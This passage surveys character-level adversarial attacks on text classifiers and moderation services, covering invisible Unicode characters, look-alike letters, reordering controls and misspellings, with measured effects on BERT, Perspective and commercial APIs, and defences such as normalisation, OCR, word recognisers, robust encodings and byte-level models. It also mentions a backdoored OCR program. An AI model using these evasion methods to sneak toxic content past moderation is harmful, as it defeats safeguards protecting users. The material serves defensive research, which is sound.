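A moderator can spot the stray apostrophe in "withou't", but other characters take up no space on the screen and leave a word looking unchanged. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) recounts how phishing emails with invisible characters in their malicious links got past Microsoft's Office 365 checks in late 2018.

### Present in the file but not on the screen

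Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, assigns a number to every character, and a font supplies the shape shown on screen. Some characters have a number but no shape or width, because they only control the text around them. A zero-width space marks a point where a line may break, which is useful in scripts such as Khmer that don't put spaces between words. Zero-width joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring letters connect. Inside an English word, all three normally have no visible effect.

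A classifier's software receives the Unicode number of every character, including invisible ones. As with a hyphen, the effect of a zero-width space inside "terrible" depends on the cleaning step and the tokeniser. If cleaning doesn't delete it, a word-dictionary model either uses the unknown token or skips the word. WordPiece also turns the whole word into the unknown token if its vocabulary lacks the character, because a zero-width space, unlike a hyphen, doesn't split the word first. Byte-level byte-pair encoding receives the character as the bytes 226, 128 and 139, which break the word into fragments.

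*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) shows how splitting words with invisible characters affects a model that translates English into French. With one invisible character after the "a" in "about", the translation of "And I think about my father" contained the French word "bout". In another version, an invisible character split "father" into "fat" and "her", and the translation mentioned "ma masse adipeuse", or "my body fat".

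### Zero-width characters and commercial services

Pajola and Conti's attack never queries its target. Their program finds negative words with VADER, a free sentiment tool, and inserts invisible characters into each, either one in the middle or one between every two letters. They first tested this on six classifiers they had trained to separate positive from negative tweets. The table gives the percentage of negative tweets that each classifier labelled positive.

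| Classifier | Unfamiliar tokens | Unaltered | One character per word | One in every gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, character sequences | Discarded | 12.06 | 22.15 | 29.63 |
| Linear, words | Discarded | 14.94 | 20.88 | 27.12 |
| Recurrent, characters | Discarded | 5.27 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Recurrent, characters | Made unknown | 7.57 | 12.53 | 21.34 |
| Recurrent, words | Discarded | 6.93 | 37.75 | 37.19 |
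| Recurrent, words | Made unknown | 6.25 | 37.29 | 36.62 |

The recurrent word models did about equally badly with one invisible character and with many, because one is enough to make a word unfamiliar. Only the recurrent character models were more vulnerable with an unknown token, although Pajola and Conti write that this is generally true of models that have one. For the word models, it made almost no difference whether the software discarded the altered word or replaced it with the unknown token.

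The attack failed only against the recurrent character model that discards unfamiliar characters, since discarding them restores the original word. The model's error rate should therefore have stayed at 5.27%, but it fell to 3.72%. The attack program may also have changed the spacing, because it splits each tweet into words and rejoins them.

Pajola and Conti then tested 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 1,094 hateful tweets from the three-label collection that Gröndahl and colleagues had also used, each containing a word that VADER scores as negative. The table shows the median score from the six services that rate toxicity or negativity.

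| Service | Unaltered | One character per word | One in every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective (toxicity) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator (offensiveness) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend (negativity) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language (negativity) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding (negativity) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
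| Microsoft Text Analytics (negativity) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Invisible characters changed the output of four translators and two IBM tools that infer a writer's tone or personality. Of the seven services, only Amazon Comprehend was unaffected. In one case, inserting 15 invisible characters made Google Translate render "I wanna kill you" as the Italian for "I love you".

The attack affected the two moderation services much less than most of the sentiment services, and Pajola and Conti suggest that both process text as characters. Their results for Perspective are also consistent with a word dictionary, because inserting one invisible character per word lowered the median score almost exactly as much as inserting many. Pajola and Conti also point out that the scores may have stayed high because the program disguised negative words rather than toxic ones. A slur missing from VADER's list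 would have reached Perspective unchanged.

### Look-alikes, reordering and deletion

Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of change that a reader can't see or is unlikely to notice. The first inserts invisible characters. The second replaces letters with look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". The third, reordering, uses the control characters that let Arabic or Hebrew appear in the same line as English, so the letters appear on the screen in a different order from the one in the file. The fourth, deletion, adds a letter followed by a backspace, which hides the letter from the reader but not from the model.

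The attacker could make up to five changes of one class per text. A search program began with 32 random versions of each text and improved them over at most ten rounds, which took roughly 350 queries. In one example, five hidden deletions lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. The table gives the results for four open-source models.

| Model and task | Texts | Strongest result | Invisible characters |
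|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's toxicity classifier | 250 | Performance down by up to 75% | No effect |
| RoBERTa, how two sentences relate | 100 | 80.0% of targeted attacks succeeded | Harmful |
| BERT, finding names in text | 500 | 90.2% of targeted attacks succeeded | No effect |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), emotions | 500 | 79.2% of targeted attacks succeeded | No effect |

The success rates for targeted attacks look too high, because Boucher and colleagues targeted every possible label in turn, including the correct one. With three labels, about a third of the attacks on RoBERTa would have counted as successes without any change to the text. The search still succeeded 79.6% of the time when RoBERTa returned only labels, so it hardly needed the model's scores.

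*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the same kinds of change to evidence that a BERT model used to check facts. It reports that the search often altered names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim.

An attack also depends on the messaging software leaving its characters intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) used invisible and look-alike characters against spam detectors for text messages, but left out reordering because the messaging app corrupted the control character while the sender was composing the message.

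Both research teams informed the companies concerned. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), reports that more than two years later the companies had changed virtually nothing. The exception was Google Translate, which had become robust to invisible characters and look-alikes but not to reordering. Boucher suggests several reasons, including the cost of retraining large models and uncertainty over whether security staff or machine-learning staff should fix such flaws.

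### What BERT's cleaning step removes

Boucher and colleagues thought that invisible characters had no effect on three of the models either because the training data contained them or because the tokeniser ignored them. BERT's code supports the second explanation. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, has a copy of Google's tokeniser called *bert tokenizer*, which cleans the text before doing anything else. According to the documentation of the company's newer library, *tokenizers 0.22.2*, the cleaning removes control characters and turns every kind of whitespace into an ordinary space. BERT's code counts zero-width spaces and joiners as control characters, so it removes any that were inserted into "terrible" before WordPiece starts. DistilBERT uses the same tokeniser, and IBM's classifier may have done so too.

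The cleaning step also explains why the other attacks still worked. It removes backspaces but not the letters they were hiding, and it removes the control characters that rearrange a word on screen but leaves the letters in their stored order. A Cyrillic "а" is an ordinary letter, so it stays. Versions of BERT that ignore capitals also strip accents, which undoes a disguise such as "térrible". RoBERTa's tokeniser has no such cleaning step, and invisible characters did harm the model.

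Even BERT's protection depends on the software that prepares its input. In Google's TensorFlow machine-learning library, *text.FastBertNormalizer* replaces control characters with spaces instead of deleting them. If it does this to a zero-width space inside "terrible", the model receives "ter rible", with the same kind of inserted space that worked so well against the BERT-based hate-speech detectors.

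### What NFC and NFKC change

Unicode normalisation does not solve the problem, because its purpose is to make different encodings of the same text consistent. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, defines four normalisation forms. NFD splits combined characters into their parts and puts the accents in a fixed order. NFC does the same and then recombines them, so both versions of "é" become the single character.

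NFKC also replaces characters that the standard treats as variants of others. It turns the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones, the joined "ﬁ" of some fonts into "f" and "i", and "x²" into "x2". The last example shows why the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page recommends NFC for general text and NFKC mainly for identifiers such as usernames, where losing a distinction matters less.

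NFKC replaces characters using fixed tables of equivalents. A zero-width space has no equivalent in the tables, so NFKC leaves it in place. The Cyrillic "а" has none either, because it is a separate letter that looks like the Latin one. Merging letters from different alphabets would make NFKC a poor standard for ordinary writing.

Two further steps fill these gaps. The first deletes the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable, meaning that software should normally display nothing for them. The developer paultendo notes in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* that these include the zero-width space and the soft hyphen, which shows only where a word breaks at the end of a line. The second step replaces look-alike characters using a table that the Unicode Consortium publishes. The table below shows what each operation does on its own to altered versions of "terrible".

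| Alteration | NFC | NFKC | Delete ignorable characters | Replace look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide "e" | Unchanged | Restored | Unchanged | Restored |
| Zero-width space | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored | Unchanged |
| Cyrillic "е" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored |
| Ordinary hyphen | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Hyphen remains |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes a procedure for detecting deceptive names. The procedure puts the characters in display order, applies NFD, deletes ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alikes, and applies NFD again. If two names give the same result, a person could confuse them.

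The result is meant for comparison, not for reading. For example, the procedure turns the digit 1 into a lower-case "l", so "11" becomes "ll". Some of this output would be unlike the normal text a classifier was trained on. The look-alike table covers about 6,565 characters, and paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* counted 31 that the table and NFKC treat differently. One of these is probably the long "ſ" of old printing, which looks like an "f" but which NFKC turns into an "s". The order in which a developer applies the two can therefore change the text that reaches the model.

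### Languages that need these characters

Deleting every invisible character is usually safe in English, but it damages text in other languages. In Persian, the same letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names" without it. The usual spelling of the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner. Many emoji depend on joiners too. A family or a person with a profession is often a sequence of simpler emoji, which appear separately if the joiners are deleted.

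The Unicode Consortium's rule for identifiers allows joiners only where they can affect the appearance of the text, such as between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect. A text classifier could apply the same rule, which would remove every joiner from "terrible" but keep those that Persian needs. In Tamil, however, most of the sequences that the rule allows look the same with or without the joiner, so an attacker could still use them.

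Look-alike replacement causes similar problems. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, consists entirely of letters that resemble Latin ones, so the table would turn it into "cop". Other Russian words would become mixtures of the two alphabets, and a multilingual classifier would no longer recognise words it had learned.

Boucher proposes looking for words that mix alphabets, since people often combine languages in a sentence but rarely in a single word. The software could then convert the letters that don't match to the word's main alphabet and leave ordinary Russian words unchanged. He warns against discarding mixed words, because an attacker could use that rule to delete any word. The method misses look-alikes within one alphabet, such as a capital "I" in place of a lower-case "l", and words that consist only of foreign look-alikes.

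### Reading the text from an image

A defender can avoid most of these rules by giving the model only what a reader would see. To do this, the defender renders the text as an image and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the image back into plain text for the model. Invisible characters do not appear in the image, and an OCR program set to read English will usually read a Cyrillic "а" as the Latin letter.

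Boucher and colleagues tested OCR on the altered sentences they had created for the French translation model, 500 for each class of change. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike characters. But OCR was only partly responsible, because the software applied the reordering and deletion controls before drawing the image. That step takes much less computation and could work without OCR.

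On unaltered text, the defence lowered the translations' BLEU score, which is based on overlap with a human translation, by 6.2%. OCR errors caused the loss, so a better OCR program would reduce it. Boucher and colleagues did not measure the loss for a toxicity or spam classifier. It might be smaller, since a misread word can spoil a translation without changing a label, but a moderation service would also have to render every comment as an image and run OCR on it.

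The OCR program must itself be trustworthy. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes how an attacker could tamper with such a program so that it adds invisible characters to its output whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. Deleting ignorable characters after OCR would be a simple precaution for English text.

### The ordinary hyphen

None of these methods removes the hyphen from "ter-rible". NFC and NFKC don't change it, Unicode doesn't class it as ignorable, and the look-alike table can only replace it with another kind of hyphen. Even an OCR program that works perfectly will include the hyphen in its output.

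The defences against invisible characters work by removing differences between the stored text and the displayed text, which software can do without knowing which word the writer intended. The visible hyphen in "ter-rible" creates no such difference to remove. Languages other than English also have legitimate marks inside words. Catalan spelling, for example, requires a raised dot, so the Unicode Consortium recommends allowing it in identifiers.

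A defender can still delete all punctuation, which Formento and colleagues found reduces accuracy, or search for disguised versions of listed insults, as Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano did. But to keep the hyphen in "re-sign" and remove it from "ter-rible", the software has to work out which word the writer meant.

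## Recognising the intended word before classifying, 2019 to 2020

Removing the hyphen from "ter-rible" is trivial once software has identified the intended word as "terrible". Gao and colleagues tried an autocorrect package that processed each word separately. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network, called a word recogniser, that also uses the rest of the sentence. The recogniser rewrites the sentence, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. Because the two models are separate, one recogniser can be used with several classifiers and trained on unlabelled text.

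### Guessing a word from its letters and neighbours

For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each character in between, but not their order. "Terrible" becomes an initial t, a final e, and one e, two r's, an i, a b and an l. "Terirble" produces the same input. Pruthi and colleagues took this design from a 2017 network by Keisuke Sakaguchi and others, who drew on research showing that people can read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last stay in place.

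Some different words, such as "form" and "from", are also encoded identically for the recogniser, so it needs context to choose between them. It uses an LSTM to read the sentence in both directions and, for each word it receives, picks one from a list of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to reproduce the original words of film reviews from altered versions. They used four kinds of edit: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, inserting a character, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

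The recogniser often returns "unknown" for rare words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to handle this. The first passes the word through unchanged. The second replaces it with a neutral word, "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The third uses another recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews, with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

In a test with one random edit in every word of four or more letters, except very common words, the recogniser got 10.2% of words wrong when it left unknown words unchanged. Using the larger model as a fallback for those words lowered the error rate to 6.9%. Much of the improvement probably came from the 5.25% of test words that the first recogniser had never seen in training. The larger model alone did worse than this combination, at 8.7%. After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector that also uses context,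 got 11.2% wrong.

### Results on film reviews

Pruthi and colleagues then attacked classifiers that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their program tries every allowed edit to a sentence until one changes the label. If none does and a second edit is allowed, the program keeps the most damaging first edit and tries every allowed edit to the remaining words. It never changes the first or last letter of a word.

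One edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. Accuracy could fall below the 50% or so expected from guessing because this attacker keeps searching until the answer is wrong. People still recognised the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after one edit. The last three columns show the recogniser with each way of handling unknown words.

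| Allowed edit | No defence | Adversarial training | Pass through | Larger model | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Swap | 64.1 | 69.2 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| Deletion | 59.2 | 63.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| Insertion | 46.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| Neighbouring key | 54.3 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Any of the four | 45.8 | 47.0 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |

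Pruthi and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They repeatedly attacked BERT and trained it on the edits that had fooled it, until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. This raised that accuracy by 4 to 6 points when the attacker was limited to one kind of edit, but by only 1.2 points when the attacker could choose among all four. When the attacker could make two edits of any kind, the trained model was 20.2% accurate, compared with 24.6% for the original. The model had learned the altered texts it was shown, but that didn't help when the attacker altered other words.

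With the recogniser and the neutral word, BERT's accuracy recovered to 75.0% after one edit and 68.0% after two. Swapping inner letters did no damage because it doesn't change the recogniser's input. Insertions remained the most harmful single kind of edit.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word can lower accuracy when a rare word matters. Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 200 examples. The neutral word lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced some correctly spelled names. Passing unknown words through did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and gave 84.5% after one edit. Sperduti and Moreo object more broadly that language has no single standard form ("labor" and "labour" are both correct) and that correcting text first can erase traces of dialect that a task needs.

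*NeuSpell* (2020) presents a toolkit of ten spelling correctors and reports that one of them beat Pruthi and colleagues' recognisers in most cases on the same task. But a corrector that makes fewer errors doesn't necessarily protect a classifier better. When Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser fell back on a larger model, its error rate was 6.9%, against 10.6% when it fell back on a neutral word. Yet BERT was less accurate with the larger model under every kind of attack except swaps.

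### Sensitivity: how many different inputs can an attacker produce?

Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. It measures how many different inputs an attacker can make the classifier receive, as a share of the edits tried:

S = average over sentences of [ u(V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) / n ]

Here s′₁ to s′ₙ are the altered versions of a sentence, W is the recogniser, V converts its output into the tokens the classifier receives, and u counts the distinct results. Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "terrible". The sensitivity is 1/10 if all ten become the unknown token, because the classifier then receives only one distinct input, and 1 if all ten stay distinct.

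Pruthi and colleagues measured sensitivity by altering one randomly chosen word per sentence in every allowed way. With all four kinds of edit, a recogniser that passed unknown words through had a sensitivity of 30.3% in front of a character or subword model. Using the larger fallback model for unknown words reduced this to 14.7%, and replacing them with a neutral word reduced it to 11.3%. The larger model corrects more words, but its errors can turn different edits of the same word into different real words, and the attacker can pick the most misleading one.

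When the classifier uses a word dictionary, passing a misspelling through unchanged has almost the same effect as replacing it with the neutral word, because the classifier turns nearly every misspelling into the same unknown token. Both options had a sensitivity of 11.3%, and a word-based LSTM had an accuracy of 63.2% with either. With the larger fallback model, sensitivity was 13.1% and accuracy was only 59.6%, one point better than with no defence.

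Sensitivity is a share, so it can mislead when attacks allow different numbers of edits. "Terrible" allows five swaps of neighbouring inner letters but up to 182 insertions, if the attacker can put any of 26 letters in any of seven gaps. With a word recogniser in front of BERT that passed unknown words through, average sensitivity was 39.6% for swaps and 19.2% for insertions. For "terrible", those shares would give the attacker about two distinct inputs from swaps and 35 from insertions, which helps explain why insertions did more damage despite their lower sensitivity.

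### Attackers who follow a rule and attackers who search

Without a recogniser, the models that could use parts of a misspelled word lost more accuracy than the one that couldn't. The table shows accuracy in percent when the attacker could use all four kinds of edit.

| Classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits | One edit, recogniser with neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 | 63.2 |
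| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 | 61.5 |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 | 55.2 |
| BERT, subwords | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 75.0 |

After one edit, the word model kept 74% of its original accuracy, BERT 51% and the character model 46%. This looks like the reverse of Gröndahl and colleagues' results, where inserted spaces did not harm character models but badly degraded most word models.

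The difference between the attackers can explain the reversal. Gröndahl and colleagues' program applied one rule to every text, so the result depended on how well a model coped with a typical alteration. Pruthi and colleagues' program searched for the worst alteration, so the result also depended on the number of different inputs.

Which model is more robust can depend on how many misspellings an attacker can try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word model fails on 10% of texts when a key word becomes the unknown token, while a character model fails on 5% for any given misspelling. An attacker who uses one fixed misspelling does better against the word model. An attacker who can try ten still has a 10% chance against the word model, because all ten produce the same input. Against the character model, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the ten inputs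 succeed or fail independently.

The two studies also used different texts and kinds of character model, so the attackers may not be the only cause of the reversal. But the last column of the table supports the view that they contributed. The recogniser with the neutral word, which limits the variety of inputs, added 29 points for BERT and 23 for the character model, but fewer than 5 for the word model.

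Which attacker is more realistic depends on the service. An exhaustive search needs many queries. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) reports an average of 1,574 per longer film review for this kind of attack on BERT. Such a search is impractical on a website that limits queries, but an attacker could still reuse a list of alterations that worked elsewhere.

### Robust encodings: one code for a word and its typos

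A recogniser can still return different words for different misspellings, and testing every combination of misspellings in a sentence takes far too long. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence that makes complete testing possible. It sorts words into groups, gives each group one code, and passes only the codes to the classifier. Every typo of a word also receives a code, ideally the same one as the word.

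Different words can have the same typo. "At" becomes "aut" if someone inserts a u, and "aunt" becomes "aut" if someone deletes the n. If the two words have different codes, "aut" can share a code with only one of them, so an attacker can use it to change the code of the other. Putting both words in one group prevents this, but then the classifier can't tell "at" from "aunt".

Jones and colleagues tried two ways of forming groups from 100,000 common English words. The first puts any two words that share a typo in the same group, which can create long chains. "At" and "about" end up together although they have no typo in common, because other words connect them. The second starts with every word in its own group and merges groups only while this improves the following total:

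Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Stability is higher when each word's typos lead to fewer codes, and fidelity is higher when common words have their own codes. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3. In this version, "at" and "about" can stay separate, while a rare word such as "abet" may share a code with a common one. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most common one. Each code is the most common word in its group, so BERT can process the result as ordinary text.

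The attacker may make one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under this rule, and the film reviews average about 10⁹⁷ each. But most of these versions produce the same codes. With the second grouping, 66% of the film reviews have only one possible encoding, so no combination of allowed typos can change the label. For nearly all the others, a defender can run the classifier on every possible encoding to check whether an attack within these rules could succeed.

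The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tasks, including film reviews and sentence pairs. The recogniser is the version by Pruthi and colleagues that uses the neutral word.

| System | Unaltered text | One edit allowed in every word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Word recogniser and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Robust encodings and BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

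For the 71.3% figure, a text counts as correct only if BERT labels every allowed version correctly. The other accuracy figures under attack come from a limited search, so a more thorough attacker could lower them.

Robust encodings lower accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 points on average, ranging from 3.9 on one sentence-pair task to 15.5 on another. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If every attacker could do this much damage, the averages imply that robust encodings would be more accurate overall than plain BERT once attackers had altered about 13.5% of the texts, and more accurate than the word recogniser at about 5.5%.

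### Whether these defences cover inserted punctuation

Pruthi and colleagues describe an insertion only as adding "a new character" inside a word. They don't list the characters they insert, and none of their examples contains inserted punctuation. Their recogniser distinguishes 66 characters, more than the 62 needed for digits and both cases of the English alphabet, so it can probably represent at least a few punctuation marks, though training may not have taught it to ignore them.

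If the recogniser does accept hyphens, it should make the same guess for "ter-rible" and "terr-ible", because they have the same first letter, last letter and inner characters. An attacker would then gain nothing by choosing where to put the hyphen, the choice that made apostrophes so effective against BERT. But if the software splits words at hyphens first, the recogniser receives "ter" and "rible" separately and can't rejoin them, because it returns one word for each word it receives. These are inferences from the design, not results.

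Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, tested the recogniser on 400 sentences with symbols inserted by the "intrude" attack from Eger and Benz's benchmark. The recogniser's output averaged 4.92 edits from the original sentence, compared with 3.14 for a simple spellchecker that ignores context. The recogniser also made more mistakes than the spellchecker on unaltered sentences, so the inserted symbols were not the only cause of the difference. Keller and colleagues measured how well each program restored the text, but not whether a classifier then labelled it correctly.

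Their own method reduced the distance to 1.90 edits without any training on misspellings. It uses edit distance to estimate which dictionary entries each string could represent, then uses BERT to judge which fit the sentence. In a second version, deleting a repeated character counts as less than a full edit. If the character occurs f times in the word, each deletion counts as 0.75 raised to the power f − 1. Removing all seven hyphens from "t-e-r-r-i-b-l-e" would then count as about 1.25 edits instead of 7. This version, which also has special rules for other kinds of attack, reduced the distance to 1.60. The first version took about 8 seconds per sentence, which would be slow for a busy comment section, while the recogniser took 0.1 seconds.

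Jones and colleagues' guarantee excludes punctuation because their attacker may insert only lower-case letters, so "ter-rible" does not count as a typo of "terrible". If it reaches the encoder as one word and matches no listed word or typo, it is replaced by a mask token, which indicates only that a word is missing. If the software splits it at the hyphen, "rible" could receive the code for "rifle", which is one substitution away. Either way, BERT would lose the word that revealed the opinion.

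Spaces cause the same problem. Jezabek and Singh attacked BERT defended by robust encodings on 500 film reviews, changing up to ten words in each. Accuracy was 75.8% without an attack and 72.6% when the attacker could change only letters. When the attacker could also add and remove spaces, accuracy fell to 33.8%, below the 38.8% for BERT with no defence. Jezabek and Singh note that Jones and colleagues had not designed the method for such changes.

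Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested how much both defences depend on the attacker following the rules. They ran Charmer on film reviews and lifted one rule at a time. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Rule lifted | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| Keep the first letter | 98.58 | 88.93 |
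| Keep the last letter | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Edit each word only once | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| All five | 100 | 100 |

Without the letters-only rule, Charmer defeated robust encodings almost completely. It could use every character in the dataset, including spaces and punctuation, so the result doesn't show the effect of punctuation alone. Punctuation probably played a large part, though, because Charmer's most common edits against undefended BERT inserted punctuation marks.

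Adding inserted punctuation to the list of allowed typos could extend Jones and colleagues' method. Two words rarely become the same string when someone inserts a hyphen, so this should merge few additional groups and might reduce accuracy only slightly more. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the software kept "ter-rible" together until the encoder had processed it.

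## Reading bytes instead of words: Perspective's 2022 redesign

Word recognisers and robust encodings change the text before passing it to a model with a fixed vocabulary. Jigsaw removed the vocabulary instead. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a toxicity model that reads the bytes of a comment. The model receives "St.upid" as seven bytes, six of which are the original letters in order.

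Disguised insults were only one reason for the change. Perspective had a separate model for each language, which didn't suit comments that mixed languages. Lees and colleagues tested the old service and the larger version of the new model on mixed-language comments from Perspective's traffic. The old service scored 0.716 for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones (0.5 is chance) and the new model scored 0.902, although the old service didn't support all of the languages involved. A fixed vocabulary also handles emojis poorly and is hard to extend to new languages. Jigsaw tried convolutional and BERT-based models for ten languages it wanted to add, but each was too inaccurate, too biased or too slow.

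The main obstacle to reading bytes is the length of the input. A subword averages about four bytes, so a comment has roughly four times as many bytes as subwords. In a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT, every position exchanges information with every other, so a sequence four times as long requires sixteen times as many exchanges. Jigsaw therefore used Charformer, a design introduced the year before (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021) that shortens the sequence before most of the network processes it.

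### From bytes to blocks

Charformer first looks up an embedding for each byte. A convolution then blends each embedding with those of its neighbours, using a window of five positions in Perspective's version.

The model next divides the whole sequence into blocks in four ways, with blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It averages the embeddings inside each block to get one vector per block. Every position belongs to four blocks, one of each length.

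A small scoring function, which the model learns in training, gives each block a number. At position i, the model converts the four scores p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ into weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to mix the four block vectors X₁ to X₄:

P_b = exp(p_b) / [exp(p₁) + exp(p₂) + exp(p₃) + exp(p₄)]

mixed vector at i = P₁X₁ + P₂X₂ + P₃X₃ + P₄X₄

The model then shortens the sequence by averaging neighbouring positions. Perspective's version averages them in pairs, which halves the length. The remaining layers are those of an ordinary Transformer, and the last one produces the toxicity score.

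Unlike a subword tokeniser, Charformer has no fixed list of pieces. It learns its scoring function together with the rest of the network, so training can favour whichever groupings help the model with its task. It also mixes all four groupings instead of choosing one.

### What one dot changes

This example assumes that blocks of every length start at the first letter of "stupid", and it leaves out the convolution for now. The table shows what happens to the letter "u", using invented scores.

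| Block length | Block in "stupid" | Score | Weight | Block in "st.upid" | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0 | 0.07 | u | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | up | 1 | 0.20 | .u | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | stu | 1 | 0.20 | upi | 1 | 0.37 |
| 4 | stup | 2 | 0.53 | st.u | 0 | 0.13 |

In the original word, more than half the weight goes to "stup", which is strong evidence of the insult. The dot breaks up that block. If the model has learned to give low scores to blocks with a stray dot, most of the weight moves to "u" and "upi", which contain only original letters. These blocks still provide some evidence of the insult, though weaker than "stup" did.

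The dot also shifts every later byte in the comment by one place. The two-byte blocks after "st" change from "up" and "id" to ".u", "pi" and "d" plus the next byte. This shift probably does little harm, because "stupid" starts at odd positions in some training comments and at even positions in others, so the model has already learned from both ways of dividing it.

The convolution spreads the dot's effect to a few nearby letters. If its window is centred on each letter, the vectors for "s", "t", "u" and "p" change, because the dot enters their windows and pushes another letter out. The vectors for "i" and "d" stay the same.

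### The test on disguised comments

Lees and colleagues tested the new model on Civil Comments, a public collection of English comments from news sites. They wrote a list of readable substitutes for every letter. An "a", for example, could become "4", "@" or "/\", and a vowel could also become an asterisk or disappear. A program then gave each letter the same chance of being replaced, which they raised from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points.

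They compared a byte model of 102 million parameters (the numbers a network learns) with the old Perspective, the smallest mT5, and a multilingual BERT that Jigsaw had trained on comments, which had a vocabulary of 200,000 pieces. None of them received extra training on disguised text.

All four models did about equally well on unaltered comments. Every model got worse as the rate of disguised words rose, but the byte model scored highest at every rate above zero. Lees and colleagues then trained the byte model and mT5 on comments disguised at the 30% rate. On the same ranking measure, now out of 100, the byte model fully recovered, reaching 86.0, while mT5 reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its score on unaltered comments. The 1.5-point difference between them is real but modest, and it suggests that a subword model can also learn a good deal about disguised words.

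In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues altered only the insults, but this program treated all words alike, so about 53% of six-letter words were unchanged at the 10% rate (0.9⁶) and fewer than 2% at the 50% rate. It also replaced or removed letters instead of adding dots between them. Some substitutes contained punctuation, as when "need" became "neel)", but these replaced the original letter. An inserted dot should be easier for a byte model because it leaves all the letters in place, but Lees and colleagues didn't measure this. They describe their alterations as a controlled comparison, not a realistic sample of what attackers do.

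Replacing the vocabulary with bytes improved results in other languages, but not on ordinary English. On English comments from Perspective's traffic, the multilingual BERT scored 0.982 and both sizes of byte model scored 0.977. The average scores over twelve languages were 0.840 for BERT, 0.910 for the smaller byte model and 0.919 for the larger one.

### Speed, and which languages got the new model

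Jigsaw needed a model that could score comments while people waited. The table shows how each change to a byte-level version of T5, a Google language model, affected training speed on 64 of Google's AI chips. Lees and colleagues report that these speeds correspond to how fast the models run in service.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-level T5 | 200 | 18.3 |
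| With Charformer | 134 | 26.5 |
| Without the part that generates text | 102 | 32.9 |
| Larger version | 268 | 15.0 |

Jigsaw launched the larger version on 9 December 2021. It handled about 15 requests a second, with a median delay of about 200 milliseconds. In load tests, the smaller version handled 1,000 requests a second on a single chip, with a median delay of 45 milliseconds. Jigsaw hoped to switch to it later.

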